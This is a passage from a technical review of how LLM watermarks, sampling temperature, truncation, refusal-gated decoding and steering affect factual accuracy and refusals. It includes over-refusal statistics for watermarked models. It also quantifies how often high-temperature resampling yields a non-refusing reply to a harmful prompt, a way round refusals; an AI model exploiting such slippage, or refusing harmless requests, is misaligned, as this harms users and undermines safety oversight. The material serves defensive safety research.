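| DS-1000 (Python data science) | 26.3 | 8.6 | 18.8 |
| HumanEvalPack (Java) | 31.5 | 9.5 | 22.6 |

SWEET preserved more working programs on all four, though it still lost more than a quarter of them on the data-science problems. Another experiment in the paper suggests why the exemption helps. When the researchers renamed every variable in finished programs, SWEET's AUROC fell to about 0.8, because variable names make up a large share of the high-entropy tokens in code. A programmer can usually call a variable anything, provided the name stays the same throughout, so the choice of a high-entropy token in code often doesn't affect whether the program works. The name in a factual answer can have equally high entropy, but usually only one name is right.

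### Watermarks that preserve the distribution on average

The Gumbel watermark leaves the logits alone and replaces the random draw. The key and the last few tokens give each candidate token v a number R between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the highest score R^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. If the right token has probability 0.99 and R = 0.5, its score is 0.497, and a rival with probability 0.01 beats it only if the rival's R is above 0.993. The detector checks whether the chosen tokens have unusually high values of R.

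*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang et al., 2026) sets out the proof that each token is chosen with exactly its original probability, averaged over random keys. Researchers call such schemes distortion-free. SynthID, which Google uses in Gemini, is also distortion-free. It draws candidate tokens from the model and runs them through a knockout tournament in which the key decides each round.

This guarantee covers one token at a time and only on average. With a fixed key, the standard Gumbel scheme always gives the same reply to the same prompt. If a short run of tokens recurs, so do the random numbers, which can trap the model in a loop. The software can prevent this by turning the watermark off at repeated runs. TextSeal, a variant of the Gumbel scheme, makes replies more varied by switching randomly between two keys.

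A stronger guarantee would rule out any noticeable change in behaviour. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) studies watermarks whose output no efficient test can distinguish from the unmarked model's without the key, even over many replies. Counting refusals is an efficient test, so such a watermark couldn't noticeably change the refusal rate. However, it needs some entropy in the text to survive editing. Earlier schemes that tolerate many edits needed more entropy per token as the vocabulary grew, while the paper's scheme needs only one bit of entropy at a constant fraction of tokens.

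### Truthfulness and refusals

In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, Verma, Phan and Trivedi tested KGW and Gumbel watermarks on Phi-3-Mini, Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 1. They measured truthfulness on TruthfulQA, with GPT-4o-mini scoring each answer from 0 to 5. Both watermarks lowered the scores of all four models, KGW more than Gumbel. Of three larger models, Mistral-Small-24B also scored substantially lower, but Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-27B stayed close to their scores without a watermark.

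The safety test used 3,819 prompts, and the over-refusal test used 680 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Phi-3-Mini's over-refusal rose by 14.2 per cent under KGW and 43.5 per cent under Gumbel, while its unsafe replies became less common. Qwen2-7B's over-refusal instead fell by 7.0 and 9.1 per cent respectively, and its unsafe replies rose by 1.2 and 3.9 per cent. Llama and Mistral gave more unsafe replies, but their over-refusal changed little.

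The size of these effects is uncertain because Verma and colleagues don't say whether their percentages are relative changes or percentage points. Phi-3-Mini refused about 100 of the 680 harmless prompts without a watermark. A rise of 43.5 per cent means about 44 more refusals if it is relative, but about 296 more if it is in percentage points. A separate model scored the general loss of alignment, which was appreciable only at temperatures above 0.6. Verma and colleagues scored whole replies, so their results don't show which tokens caused these effects.

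With γ = 0.25, any word is red-listed at about three-quarters of positions, so "explosive" is red as often as "dangerous". The paper's suggestion that refusals suffer from red-listed words therefore doesn't explain the direction of the changes. Training can't affect the pseudorandom split, contrary to the paper's suggestion that stronger safety training might make the important words more likely to be red. The red list also can't explain the larger rise in Phi-3-Mini's over-refusal under Gumbel, which has no red list.

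The average weakening of confident tokens under KGW doesn't fit the results either. If it were the main cause, models would refuse fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones. Instead, Phi-3-Mini refused more of both, and Qwen2-7B refused fewer of both.

### How one key can shift a whole benchmark

Another possible explanation is the seed for the first token, though this is an inference that neither study tests. No reply tokens come before the first one, so its seed comes from the end of the prompt. In a chat model, the prompt ends with control tokens that are the same for every request. If the software includes them in the seed, a fixed key gives every first token in a benchmark the same random numbers, or the same green and red lists.

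Suppose that "I" begins a refusal with probability r and that "The" begins an answer otherwise. Under the Gumbel rule, "I" wins whenever r is greater than

c = ln R_I / (ln R_I + ln R_The)

With the same random numbers throughout, the model refuses every prompt with r above c and answers every prompt with r below it. Because c is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected refusal rate over all keys is exactly right. With any one key, however, borderline prompts tend to get the same outcome, so the model looks much more cautious if c is low and more permissive if c is high.

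A shared seed could therefore move over-refusals and unsafe replies in opposite directions, as happened in both Phi-3-Mini and Qwen2-7B. It could also make the direction vary between models, because their control tokens and vocabularies differ. Repeating the benchmark with many keys would test this explanation. If it is right, the shifts under Gumbel should often change sign from key to key and average about zero. KGW would still produce an average shift, because the probabilities it changes do not return to their original values when averaged over keys.

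Sander and colleagues found little change in refusals with TextSeal. GPT-OSS-20B refused 0.7 per cent of 6,000 questions in five languages with the watermark and 0.6 per cent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. But these were ordinary questions that the model almost never refused, so there were few borderline cases where a watermark could change the outcome. The result therefore doesn't contradict the changes on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts that sound risky.

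The researchers also tested Qwen3.5-27B on 12 benchmarks of mathematics, code, knowledge and common sense. Its average score at temperature 0.6 was 70.6 per cent with or without the watermark. At temperature 1 it was 69.1 per cent with the watermark and 69.3 per cent without. When the researchers repeated some benchmarks with other random seeds and keys, the scores varied as much as they had between watermarked and unwatermarked replies. A difference measured with only one key may therefore be due to chance rather than the watermark.

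### Choosing the best of several replies

In Verma and colleagues' remedy, the watermarked model generates several replies to each prompt, and a reward model trained on human preferences picks the one it scores highest. This doesn't require knowing which tokens matter. With four replies per prompt, all four of the original models scored at least as high on truthfulness as they did without the watermark. Unsafe replies and over-refusals generally fell too. Two replies were often enough, and choosing between them hardly affected detection of the watermark.

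The paper derives the expected gain by assuming that reward scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of n replies then scores on average at least

σ√(ln n) / √(π ln 2)

above a single reply. The gain is 0.56σ for two replies, and the bound gives 0.80σ for four, where the exact value is 1.03σ. Two replies are therefore enough to restore the average reward if the watermark lowered it by less than 0.56σ. Further replies add less and less.

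Using a reward model to choose the best of several marked replies compensates for the watermark's damage without removing its cause. Verma and colleagues compare this best reply with a single unmarked reply, but choosing among several unmarked replies would also raise the unmarked score. The method can correct a date only if at least one reply contains the right date and the reward model ranks that reply highest. It works best on uncertain answers, where the model will probably write the right token in some attempts.

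The standard Gumbel scheme always gives the same reply to a prompt, so the researchers had to modify it to produce alternatives. Their version turns the Gumbel scores into new probabilities and samples from those, but it no longer preserves the original distribution, even on average. With only two candidates, a token's probability falls on average from 0.90 to 0.816, or from 0.99 to 0.963. The repair therefore makes the model's confident choices less likely and relies on the reward model to reject the resulting mistakes.

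### Facts copied from a supplied passage

Ye and colleagues come much closer to locating the damage. They took the supplied passages from Wikipedia. Each test used 1,000 questions, divided equally among numbers, identifiers such as names and codes, dates and times, and descriptive facts. They generated the watermarked and unwatermarked replies with the same sampling settings and schedule of random seeds.

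The paired accuracy measure must subtract corrected answers from new errors because changing the random draws can flip answers in both directions. Under TextSeal, 7.7 per cent of answers changed from right to wrong and 3.8 per cent changed from wrong to right, a net loss of 3.9 percentage points after rounding. Counting only the new errors would have roughly doubled the apparent loss. The 95 per cent interval for the net loss is 1.8 to 5.8 points.

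Watermarks aren't comparable at the same nominal strength, so the researchers tuned each one to a chosen detection rate. At the 90 per cent setting, the detector caught 90 per cent of marked replies while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of unmarked ones. They then tested two repairs, retuning the watermark each time to restore the detection rate. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy Llama 3.1 8B lost.

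| Watermark at 90% detection | No repair | Factual tokens exempt | Factual tokens exempt and attention restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 12.9 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| SWEET | 15.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| GumbelSoft | 8.3 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| DiPmark | 6.8 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Gumbel-Max | 3.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| SynthID-style | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The first repair uses software to recognise names, dates, numbers and similar items in the passage, then removes the watermark's effect on the scores of those tokens. This alone eliminated four-fifths of KGW's loss, even though the rest of the text probably had to carry a stronger watermark to keep the detection rate at 90 per cent. Most of the direct damage therefore came from a limited set of tokens.

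The size of the improvement doesn't exactly measure the damage at factual positions, because the published formula exempts particular tokens from the KGW bonus wherever they occur. At a factual position, the correct token can't receive the bonus, but a wrong token that doesn't appear in the passage still can. The formula should work best when the likely wrong answers are other facts from the same passage. Every passage in this test contained at least three facts of the same type, so such wrong answers were available.

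The share of damage that the repair removed also depended on the watermark's strength. For KGW on Llama, exempting factual tokens cut the loss from 2.1 to 1.5 points at 50 per cent detection, and from 22.3 to 8.7 points at 98 per cent. These cuts removed 29 and 61 per cent of the loss, compared with 81 per cent at the middle setting. The difference at the weakest setting is only six answers in 1,000, too few to show where most of the damage occurred.

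### Why SWEET failed to protect the facts

SWEET lost more accuracy than KGW in all nine comparisons, which covered Llama, Mistral and Qwen models at three detection rates. On Llama, the first repair, which exempts factual tokens, reduced SWEET's loss from 15.0 to 1.9 points. SWEET already leaves low-entropy positions alone, so this exemption can make a direct difference only at positions above its entropy threshold. A small set of tokens that the threshold did not protect caused most of the loss.

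Ye and colleagues also measured entropy at the factual tokens and report that many lay above SWEET's threshold of 0.695. If the unit is nats, the threshold is just above 0.693, the entropy of an even two-way choice. SWEET would then exempt every two-way choice, including the one at "Nay", and each exposed factual token must have had at least three possible continuations. Some of these may have been different ways to write the same fact, and choosing between those does no harm. The published comparison gives average entropies for the four types of fact, so it doesn't show what share of factual tokens were exposed.

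The threshold explains why SWEET protected few of these facts, but not why it did worse than KGW. One possible reason, which the table of losses can't confirm, is that SWEET needed a stronger bonus to reach the same detection rate. With γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, KGW raises the average chance of a green token from 25 to 39 per cent at an even split, 37 per cent at a 77–23 split and only 26 per cent at a 99–1 split. Leaving out nearly certain tokens helps the detector, because they add to the count but provide little signal. But leaving out a 77–23 choice discards almost as much signal as leaving out an even one. If SWEET made up for this with a larger bonus, it would have disturbed the factual tokens above its threshold more than KGW did.

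At the setting that gave 90 per cent detection, the KGW watermark visibly distorted the text. One marked answer in the paper begins "Fasting glucrose range". Average perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is according to a language model, rose from 1.45 to 12.98. Losses may therefore be smaller in longer or more varied replies, where a weaker bonus can be enough for detection.

### Earlier words and later facts

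The second repair addresses prefix drift, which weakens the model's attention to the evidence. To test whether the effect builds up, Ye and colleagues asked three questions about one passage and moved the target question from first to last. The watermarked model attended less to the relevant evidence when it answered that question later, while the order made much less difference without a watermark.

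Accuracy followed the same pattern. The loss caused directly by bias on factual tokens stayed fairly steady through the reply, but the loss that remained after exempting those tokens grew, and after about 70 tokens it was the larger of the two. This supports the view that harm accumulates, at least in longer replies. The first repair still removed most of KGW's overall loss, which suggests that many of the tested facts came early in the replies.

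To counter the drift, the researchers increased the model's attention to the factual parts of the passage by an amount calibrated on separate examples. Adding this to the first repair cut KGW's accuracy loss on Llama from 2.4 to 0.9 points. The improvement is causal evidence that attention matters, but drift may not account for all the recovered accuracy, since stronger attention to those parts might also improve answers without a watermark.

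Using both repairs together can't always recover from a badly altered prefix. In one case, a passage about blood sugar gave a fasting range, a peak and a night-time low. The watermarked model wrote garbled text, and the repaired version gave the correct range but then described the other value as "not listed". At 98 per cent detection, KGW still lost 6.3 points with both repairs.

### Fluent errors

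Watermarked text can contain factual errors and still read well. In another answer about the same blood-sugar readings, the watermark changed a range of 145–162 to 145–160 and a low of 78 to 73. In a legal example, a SynthID-style watermark changed the case name "Doe v. Smith" to "Doe v. Smithson". The wrong answer had a perplexity of 3.31, lower than the correct answer's 4.17, so a fluency check would have scored it higher.

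Ye and colleagues also found that other repairs reduced perplexity and factual loss to different degrees. DoLa, a general method that compares predictions from different layers of the model, cut perplexity under KGW from 12.98 to 2.84 but reduced the factual loss only from 12.9 to 9.6 points. Exempting factual tokens from the watermark cut perplexity only to 6.20 but reduced the factual loss to 2.4 points. The perplexities of individual right and wrong factual tokens overlapped substantially.

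Verma and colleagues also found that fluency alone didn't show which of several replies was safer or more truthful. On Llama-3.1-8B, picking the reply with the lowest perplexity didn't improve reward under KGW and improved it only slightly under Gumbel, however many replies they generated.

According to Ye and colleagues, *Factuality beyond coherence* (Hastuti and colleagues, 2025) had already found that watermarked medical text could stay coherent while a dosage, date or identifier changed. The study used a GPT-based judge and suggested that factual accuracy can suffer more than coherence. It didn't isolate the errors that the watermark itself caused, which the paired comparison is meant to do.

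### Gates that adapt or learn

A fixed entropy threshold that suits prose may be wrong for code. *CATMARK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets the threshold while the model writes. It groups positions with similar next-token distributions and calculates the average entropy of each group. If the average is h, the threshold exempts roughly the e^(−h) share of the group with the lowest entropy. An average of 0.1 exempts about 90 per cent of positions, and an average of 1 about 37 per cent.

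With this adaptive gate, 82.3 per cent of a Qwen coding model's HumanEval programs passed, compared with 74.4 per cent under KGW. SWEET matched the adaptive gate's pass rate with a threshold of 1.2, but its detector had a lower AUROC, 0.893 against 0.970. On MATH-500, the adaptive gate scored 71.6 per cent, SWEET at most 70.0 and KGW 68.6. These gains are useful, but the gate still relies on the assumption that the tokens to protect are those with the lowest entropy in their group.

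The gate may also fail to protect the first tokens of a refusal. Until a group has enough past examples, its threshold is zero, and the software watermarks every token with positive entropy. If the groups reset with each reply, almost none of the first few tokens are exempt, however certain the model is.

*Learning to Watermark* (Wang, Shu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the threshold with a small neural network. For each token, the network receives the token's entropy, the share of tokens already marked, and a numerical summary of the preceding text's meaning. The researchers trained it on 10,000 news-like texts to balance detection against text quality. One part of the quality objective rewards marked text for staying close in meaning to the unmarked text, and another explicitly encourages marking high-entropy tokens.

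In principle, a gate could learn to protect a name or a dose even when its entropy is high. This training does little to encourage that, because changing one digit may hardly affect a summary of a whole passage's meaning, and the entropy objective discourages it. The paper's main evidence of better quality is lower perplexity, which can occur even when the text contains factual errors.

MorphMark, another adaptive design, shrinks the bonus when the model assigns little probability to the green list. Ye and colleagues tested it on facts at 90 per cent detection, and it lost 12.1 points, close to KGW's 12.9 on Llama. Reducing the distortion of confident predictions again failed to protect the facts.

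Entropy is more useful for detecting a watermark than for deciding where to put it. The EWD method leaves generation unchanged and gives high-entropy tokens more weight in the detector's count. In Zhang and colleagues' test on HumanEval, this raised the AUROC for KGW from 0.734 to 0.964, with almost the same share of working programs. For the Gumbel scheme in TextSeal, weighting by entropy lowered the median chance of a false match from about 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 160 million. With a more sensitive detector, KGW could reach the same detection rate using a smaller bonus, which would reduce the damage to factual tokens whatever their entropy.

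## Sampling temperature, truncation and guidance

A high temperature always moves probability towards unlikely tokens, whereas a watermark favours tokens pseudorandomly. Operators raise the temperature to get more varied replies, for example in fiction or when they plan to pick the best of several attempts. In a long answer, the main danger is that a single very unlikely token can turn the rest of the text into nonsense. If the software excludes the least likely tokens, models keep most of their refusals even at temperature 2.

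### Cutting off the unlikely tail

Truncation rules discard unlikely tokens before each draw. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p, which *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) introduced, keeps every token whose probability is at least a fraction m of the most probable token's:

pᵢ ≥ m × maxⱼ pⱼ

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with m = 0.1. The cutoff is 0.08 when the most probable token has probability 0.8, but only 0.005 when that token has probability 0.05, so the rule keeps more tokens when the model is uncertain.

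The result depends on whether the software applies min-p before or after the temperature. If it applies the temperature first, a token survives when its original probability is at least m^T times that of the top token. With m = 0.05, the cutoff is 1/20 of the top token's original probability at T = 1, but only 1/400 at T = 2. The table gives the results of both orders for earlier examples, along with the top token's probability at T = 2.

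| Original distribution | No truncation | Min-p after temperature | Min-p before temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, one rival | 91% | 91% | 100% |
| 0.99, a hundred equal rivals | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.99, ten thousand equal rivals | 9% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.77, one rival ("Nay") | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Min-p therefore keeps a long tail of unlikely tokens from displacing a confident prediction, but one plausible alternative can still displace a half-remembered fact. Top-p removes less of a long tail when it is applied after temperature. With p = 0.95, it would keep about 90 of the hundred rivals and leave the top token at 52 per cent. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) proposes a rule that chooses which tokens to keep independently of temperature. After "The capital of France is", this rule kept only "Paris" at both T = 1 and T = 5, while the other rules let in unrelated tokens.

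### Nonsense more often than wrong answers

La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen open models of 1.7 to 12 billion parameters on 50 school mathematics problems and 50 harder multiple-choice questions. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions and the other seven lost at most 10. Training affected the size of the loss, as Llama-3.1-8B lost 38 points while Hermes-3, which has the same base model but different later training, lost 19.

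Most of the lost correct answers became failures to answer. In the six fragile models, the share of replies that hit the length limit or never gave an answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points, but the share of completed wrong answers didn't rise. Claude Fable 5.1 labelled a sample of replies without being shown their temperature, and it judged every sampled Llama-3.1-8B reply that hit the length limit at temperature 1.3 to be degenerate text.

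This pattern fits accumulating harm better than harm caused by a few decisive tokens. Any position where the model is confident but its next-token distribution has a long tail can produce the stray token that starts a collapse, and a longer reply has more such positions. In a further test up to temperature 2, all three models collapsed at a lower temperature on the multiple-choice questions, whose answers were about twice as long as those to the mathematics problems.

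Removing the tail of unlikely tokens recovered most of the lost accuracy. In the four fragile models that La Rosa tested with truncation, every rule improved accuracy at temperature 1.3, and the best rule for each model and task brought it to within six points of its level at 0.7. In the models that had kept their accuracy, no rule showed a clear gain over plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0. The largest apparent gain was 3.3 points, but with only 50 questions per task, a real gain of up to 9 points remains possible. La Rosa also cites a reanalysis by Schaeffer and colleagues in which min-p's advantage over other rules disappeared once all the rules were tuned equally.

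### Temperature and remembered facts

A collapse is less likely when factual answers are short. Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, limited answers to five tokens and raised the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.2. They tested five models on questions from three datasets, with ten attempts at each temperature. Accuracy fell steadily in every model. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters lost the most, in some cases more than 60 per cent of their accuracy, while GPT-4o-mini and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost less.

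The test exaggerates the net loss because it included only questions that the model had answered correctly at temperature 0, which left no wrong answers that could become right.

Fastowski and colleagues also recorded each fact's breaking temperature, the first at which fewer than half the attempts were right. Facts with higher entropy at temperature 0 tended to break sooner, but the correlation was modest, averaging −0.48 across models and −0.24 for GPT-4o-mini. This may be partly because their entropy measure covered only the ten most probable tokens, so it missed the long tails that make a confident token fragile. It also averaged over the whole answer, which can hide a spike in entropy at the commitment step.

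Newer and larger models are much less sensitive to changes within the range of ordinary settings. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures 0 and 1 on 1,094 questions about little-known subjects, using two Qwen models, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma-4-31B. The share of complete answers changed by at most 0.46 percentage points in each model, and none of the changes was statistically significant. This share was already low, at about 16 per cent for Qwen3.6-35B, so there were few correct answers to lose. Answers that flipped in opposite directions could also have cancelled out in the net change.

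### Refusals at ordinary temperatures

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 makes refusals less consistent but not steadily rarer. In *The Instability of Safety*, a judge model sorted four models' replies to 876 harmful prompts into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Depending on the model, the label varied between random seeds for 5 to 12 per cent of prompts at temperature 0 and 13 to 24 per cent at temperature 1. But full compliance was least common at temperature 1, at 3.0 per cent. According to the paper, less coherent replies may explain this, so it isn't evidence that a higher temperature makes models safer.

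In Llama-3.1-8B, the changes occurred mostly in requests where the boundary of harm is unclear. In the paper, a prompt counts as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies received the same label. 89 per cent of copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22 per cent of hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. This matches the earlier calculation that a weak disturbance mainly affects prompts to which the model already gives mixed responses.

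### Refusal-gated decoding

*Refusal-Gated Decoding*, by Howard, Su and colleagues, presents a method for using high temperatures without losing the refusals that a model gives under greedy decoding. It works as follows:

1. The model generates up to three tokens greedily. After each one, the software compares the text with a list of known refusal openings.
2. If the text no longer fits any opening, the software discards it and samples a fresh reply to the original prompt at high temperature.
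3. If the text still fits after three tokens, the model continues greedily, for up to 128 tokens in all, with the same check.
4. If the text still fits when the reply ends or reaches the limit, the user receives this greedy reply.

Text fits if it already begins with a listed opening or could still become one as more tokens are added. For example, "I" fits because it could become "I cannot". The discarded tokens don't affect the new sample, so when the gate detects no refusal, the reply comes from the same distribution as in plain high-temperature sampling. The gate thus selects which prompts to protect, without needing to identify which tokens in the refusal matter most.

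The list combines general refusal phrases with 2 to 20 phrases learned separately for each model. A learned phrase had to indicate a refusal at least 98 per cent of the time on the training prompts. This threshold excluded openings such as "I can help", which sometimes lead to a refusal but usually don't.

The researchers tested seven Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They used 2,650 prompts from three safety benchmarks, including 1,300 that the models should refuse and 1,350 that they should answer. For each prompt, they sampled ten replies of up to 128 tokens at each of three temperatures (1, 1.5 and 2). They counted a reply as a refusal if at least two of three classifier models labelled it a refusal. These labels agreed with the majority of human annotators on 45 of 50 replies.

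Every model also used truncation, so the experiment measures how temperature affects refusals once much of the tail of unlikely tokens is removed. Truncation was essential for Llama-3.1-8B. With its default top-p of 0.9, 99.97 per cent of replies in a pilot at temperature 2 were degenerate, so the researchers switched to a truncation rule that adapts better to the distribution.

At temperature 2, plain sampling preserved 91.9 per cent of greedy refusals on average, and the gate preserved 98.3 per cent. The gate had a larger effect on the chance that a user gets past a refusal by trying repeatedly. The table shows the percentage of prompts refused under greedy decoding for which at least one of ten samples was a coherent reply that didn't refuse.

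| Model | Plain sampling, T = 1 | Plain sampling, T = 2 | Gate, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2 | 25.1 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9 | 20.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2 | 28.4 | 6.3 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5 | 20.3 | 4.7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9 | 38.2 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8 | 14.5 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 15.6 | 2.0 |

The failures were concentrated in a minority of prompts. At temperature 2, 6.2 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's samples on 1,019 harmful prompts it had refused were coherent non-refusals. If every prompt had carried the same risk, about 47 per cent would have produced at least one such reply in ten samples, but the published totals imply that at most 27 per cent did.

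For prompts that the model would answer, the gate added 2.2 to 4.3 per cent to the typical response time. Generating a complete greedy reply before checking it preserved refusals equally well but took almost twice as long. A variant that first predicts the outcome from the model's internal state reduced the delay to at most 0.5 per cent. Two classifiers that judged only the prompt preserved a similar share of refusals, but on one benchmark they also switched to greedy decoding for up to 77 per cent of the prompts that the model would have answered.

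The gate preserves greedy refusals even when they are mistaken. On prompts that the models should have answered, it lowered the answer rate at temperature 2 by 0.6 to 8.1 percentage points compared with plain sampling, which sometimes avoids a mistaken refusal by chance. The gate adds no protection when the greedy reply complies with a harmful request. It can also miss refusals whose openings are not on its list, such as those that change the subject or dispute the premise.

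### Different openings, same refusal

Qwen2.5-7B usually still refuses harmful prompts when sampling changes its stock opening. Under greedy decoding, it began 87 of its 91 refusals of harmful JailbreakBench prompts with "I'm sorry, but I". At temperature 2, 43 per cent of samples departed from the greedy opening within the first four tokens, yet 93.4 per cent of the model's refusals on that benchmark survived. The two percentages come from slightly different sets of prompts. Even if every lost refusal came from a sample with a changed opening, roughly 85 per cent of the samples with changed openings must still have refused.

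*Refusal-Gated Decoding* also measured how the wording changed on all the harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding. As the temperature rose from 1 to 2, the share of samples that began with a listed refusal phrase fell from 72.5 to 47.3 per cent, while coherent non-refusals rose only from 4.3 to 6.2 per cent. Most of the samples that lost the stock phrase refused in other ways, for example with "I must emphasize" followed by a warning.

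These results fit the evidence that the prompt largely determines whether the model refuses. They don't show that the opening tokens are unimportant, because at temperature 2 the model mostly replaced one refusal phrasing with another and seldom sampled a token that committed it to helping. A gate that protected only the exact words "I'm sorry" would therefore prevent many harmless changes.

Changed wording may still weaken a refusal. An internal feature associated with refusing was active at 56 per cent of the first four positions when samples kept the greedy opening, and at 26 per cent when they used a different opening from the list. The feature may simply respond to the stock words, so the difference doesn't show that the reworded refusals were easier to overturn.

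Refusals were nearly always apparent early in the response. Of 8,512 refusals under greedy decoding across the seven models, only 31 started out as compliant answers. In 29 of those, the model declined before providing any of the requested content. The count excludes any refusals that would have come after the 128-token limit, and all the models ran without a separate reasoning stage.

### Steering the first two tokens

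SafeDecoding, a 2024 method by Xu and colleagues, tests the opening's influence more directly. For the first few tokens, it shifts the model's next-token distribution towards that of an expert, a version of the model trained further on safety. The model then writes the rest of the reply without the expert. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* tested SafeDecoding on Llama-3.1-8B, steering only the first two tokens. The table gives percentages at temperature 2.

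| Outcome and benchmark | Plain sampling | Refusal gate | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly refused, JailbreakBench | 86.3 | 92.3 | 99.7 |
| Rightly refused, XSTest | 91.3 | 96.3 | 98.1 |
| Rightly refused, WildJailbreak | 71.9 | 75.7 | 93.4 |
| Rightly answered, JailbreakBench | 88.1 | 86.4 | 33.9 |
| Rightly answered, XSTest | 88.5 | 86.5 | 56.2 |
| Rightly answered, WildJailbreak | 93.0 | 91.9 | 70.9 |

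Changing only two tokens reversed many outcomes, including most correct answers to harmless JailbreakBench prompts. This is strong evidence that the first tokens can determine whether a model refuses. Temperature does less damage at the same positions because it rarely produces the tokens that reverse the decision, whereas the expert makes them more likely. The expert was trained for the older Llama 3, so a better-matched one might refuse fewer harmless requests.

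A softer version of the refusal gate had a similar side effect. When Llama's greedy token no longer fitted the list but tokens that could continue a refusal had a combined probability of at least 5 per cent, this version inserted the most probable of them and continued. On WildJailbreak at temperature 2, it preserved 99.3 per cent of greedy refusals, compared with 98.5 per cent for the ordinary gate. On JailbreakBench, however, the share of replies that correctly refused or answered fell from 89.4 to 84.0 per cent.

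### Guidance at uncertain tokens

In reasoning tasks, researchers have tested entropy directly as a rule for where to intervene. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, used classifier-free guidance, which compares the model's prediction with its prediction after a misleading prompt. Their misleading prompt was the phrase "OUTPUT ERROR". If P is the normal distribution and N is the one after this phrase, the guided score of each token is

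log P + 0.5 × (log P − log N)

The software then rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a token has probability 0.6 normally and 0.8 after the error phrase, and its only rival has the rest. Guidance lowers the token's probability to 0.48, which makes the rival more likely. If the token began at 0.99, the same proportional change in its odds would lower it only to 0.98. Consistent with this, when the researchers guided every token in a programming test, the top prediction changed mostly at high-entropy tokens.

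They then tested Qwen3-8B on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, with guidance restricted to different tokens.

| Where guidance applied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 73.75% |
| Every token | 73.34% |
| Entropy of 1.5 or less | 71.67% |
| Entropy above 1.5 | 78.34% |

Compared with no guidance, guiding the low-entropy tokens produced 5 fewer correct answers out of 240 (eight attempts at each of 30 problems), a drop that could easily be chance. Guiding the high-entropy tokens, only 1.9 per cent of the total, produced 11 more. Results across five models are more convincing. Guiding every token lowered accuracy in four of them, while guiding only tokens with entropy above 1.0 raised it in all five.

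These findings support leaving confident tokens alone, but they don't show that near-certain tokens are decisive. The entropy threshold of 1.5 is very high. In the earlier Qwen3-8B data, tokens with entropy above 0.672 were already in the most uncertain fifth, so the "low-entropy" group here probably included most of the forks too. Guidance is also designed to correct mistakes, and there is more to correct where the model is unsure. A random disturbance at the same positions would be unlikely to improve accuracy.

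### Learned rules and entropy alone

Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, measured directly how much sampling one token endangers an answer. They define the sampling risk at a prefix s as

risk(s) = R(s) − Σₐ p(a|s) R(sa)

where R is 1 if greedy decoding from that point gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, and p is the sampling distribution. This resembles one term of the damage formula, with greedy decoding as the original model. In one school problem, the model had to fill in the price of a pair of cleats. Greedy decoding wrote 20 and reached the right total, 115. Writing 30 instead led to 105.

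They measured this risk in 100 correct solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, at positions where the most probable token was a whole number. The few high-risk positions tended to have high entropy. This follows partly from the definition of the risk. Sampling the greedy token does no harm, so the risk can't exceed the probability of sampling a different one. When the greedy digit has probability 0.99, the risk is at most 0.01, even if every other digit would ruin the answer.

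Troshin and colleagues then trained a classifier to recognise risky positions from the model's internal state, and switched to greedy decoding at those positions. At high temperatures, this gave a better balance of accuracy and variety than min-p alone on three sets of mathematics problems. Both methods used min-p to remove unlikely tokens, so the improvement came from avoiding plausible but wrong tokens that truncation leaves in place.

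In *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding*, Su, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether entropy alone could guide such a choice. They used reinforcement learning to train a small controller that picks one of four temperature settings at every token, rewarding only correct final answers. On the MATH benchmark, Qwen3-4B scored 71 to 72 per cent with greedy decoding, 72 per cent with a controller given only entropy, and 81 to 82 per cent with a controller given the model's internal state and the number of tokens it had left.

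Some of the gap came from knowing the remaining allowance. Without that information, the controller that read the internal state scored about 78 per cent, still six points above the entropy-only version. It usually made low-entropy tokens nearly deterministic and left more randomness at high-entropy ones, but Su and colleagues found no simple rule that explained its choices. Entropy averaged over a whole solution is also an imperfect guide to correctness. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that it was lower for correct solutions than for incorrect ones on easy and medium questions, but not reliably on hard ones.

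## Activation steering at chosen tokens

Activation steering shifts a model's internal state while the model is calculating the next-token distribution, whereas temperature and guidance change the distribution afterward. Developers use steering to make a model more concise or less toxic, for example, without retraining it. They usually steer every token, which can weaken refusals even when the aim is unrelated to safety. Steering fewer tokens harms fluency less, but in tests on toxicity and emotion, choosing those tokens by entropy worked little better than choosing them at random.

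### Adding a direction to the internal state

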